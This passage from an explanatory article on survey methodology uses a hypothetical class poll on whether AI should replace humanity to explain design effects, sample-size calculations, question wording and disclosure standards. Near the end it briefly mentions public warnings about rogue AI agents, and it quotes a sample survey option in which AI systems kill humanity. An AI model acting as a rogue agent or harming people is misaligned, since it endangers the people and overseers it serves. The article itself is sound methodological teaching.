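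Even if the lecturer had picked the class at random from all the classes at the university, 40 classmates would provide less information than 40 separately chosen students, because they share a teacher and a timetable and talk to each other. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of the class and *r* is the correlation between classmates' answers. If *r* were only 0.05, the 40 students would be equivalent to about 14 chosen separately, and the Wilson interval would widen to between 2% and 35%.

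So the range of 4% to 23% is a best case, because it assumes that the 40 were a random sample of students. It helps readers see how imprecise the figure would be even then, but the lecturer shouldn't publish it as her margin of error. AAPOR allows a measure of precision for a non-probability sample only if the researchers explain the statistical model behind it. Otherwise they must state that they used a non-probability method and are giving no such measure.

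### The strongest sentence the data support

The news site could have written:

> In October 2026, four of the 40 students in a university elective on technology answered yes to the question "Should AI replace humanity?" They had just watched a talk in favour of the idea, and "unsure" was not an option.

This is accurate, but few editors would publish it. If the lecturer wants to interpret it, she can say that at least one student gave a recognizably successionist reason, but not that the view is common or rare among students.

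The slips can still help her design a better survey. They show that people confuse the question with ones about jobs and forecasts, and they include a reason, in a student's own words, that she could use in the next version.

### What a follow-up would need

Suppose the lecturer now wants to know whether support among all students at her university is closer to 2% or 5%. The university gives her a list of students, and she draws names at random. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for how many answers she needs:

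*N* = ((1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀))²

She starts by assuming that the true share, *p*₀, is 2%, and wants to notice if it is really 5% (*p*₁). Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. *N* is then ((1.96 × 0.14 + 0.84 × 0.218)/0.03)², or 233. The formula treats the number of supporters as continuous, but it can only be a whole number, so the handbook adds 1 divided by the difference of 0.03, or about 33, which brings the total to 267.

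She may instead want to show that support is *below* 5% when it is really 2%. Then *p*₀ is 5% and *p*₁ is 2%, and the same calculation gives 364. The number is higher because chance moves the result more when she is testing against 5%. Planning for the larger number is sensible, since she doesn't know in advance which claim she will want to make.

Weighting further raises the number of answers the lecturer needs. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults about AI through a probability panel and reported a design effect of 1.68, which gives an effective sample size of 1,330/1.68, or about 790. With the same design effect, the lecturer would need 364 × 1.68, or about 610 answers. This figure is cautious, because a survey of one university would probably need less weighting than a national one. If 30% of students respond, she would have to invite about 2,000.

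These numbers allow only for chance, not for careless answers or for students who ignore the invitation because the subject bores them.

The lecturer also needs at least two wordings, assigned at random. One should be a scenario that specifies how humanity ends and what the successors are like, and the other could be her original question. If 10% again say yes to the original but only 3% approve of the scenario, most of the support in her class probably came from the question's vagueness.

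Comparing two wordings takes more people than testing one figure against a fixed number, because chance affects both results. The method in *Proportion tests*, a guide from the University of Virginia's StatLab, requires 588 students per wording for the same 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 5%, but only 194 per wording for a difference between 3% and 10%. So she could give the scenario to 610 students and the original question to another 200, though she might miss a small effect of wording.

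After the main question, she should ask students to explain their answer in their own words, and then check whether they understood the scenario. If the check came first, students might borrow ideas for their explanations from its answer options, such as "the AI systems killed them". If support is between 2% and 5%, about 12 to 30 of the 610 students will be supporters, few enough for her to read each of their explanations twice. The comprehension check covers only the easiest of the four standards for being informed, but it would have identified the student who was thinking about office work.

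### What to disclose, and why the date matters

The reader had to write to the lecturer to learn any of this. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists what researchers should publish with their results. The list includes the wording of the questions and any earlier information likely to have influenced the answers, so the lecturer would have had to mention the talk. The list does not include the response rate, and AAPOR's code allows researchers up to 30 days after a request to release the records needed to calculate it. That is too slow for a survey about replacement, because a small difference in who responds can multiply or erase the measured support for a rare view, and most readers will have lost interest within a month.

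The date of a survey about AI matters a great deal and is easy to leave out. In April 2025, 56% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 70% said so in March 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61% are now, while the figure for conservatives hardly changed. Opinion at a university with mostly liberal students could therefore have changed much more than in the country as a whole. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also report rising concern in roughly the age group of most students. None of these questions was about replacement, but a class's answers from 2023 would be poor evidence of what students think today, partly because the class would have had much less capable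 AI in mind.

Some opinions about AI change more slowly. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between March and September 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. An old figure may still be roughly right, but readers need to know how old it is to consider whether it is.

Comparing polls from different dates can also mislead when their wording differs. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. The 73% in Quinnipiac's September poll doesn't necessarily show a surge in concern over those six months, because Quinnipiac named AI and asked about a possible threat to human survival, which is much easier to worry about than the end of the human race. Its poll also followed widely discussed warnings about rogue AI agents.

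Anyone who publishes a figure on replacement should therefore state:

- the exact question, including the scenario and every answer option
- what respondents had read, heard or answered before it, and in what order
- who paid for the survey and who ran it
- which population it was meant to describe, how respondents were recruited, whether it was a probability sample, and what they received for taking part
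- the first and last dates on which people answered
- how many people were invited, how many answered, and how many were excluded and why
- how the answers were weighted, or that they were not
- whether AI produced or sorted any of the answers
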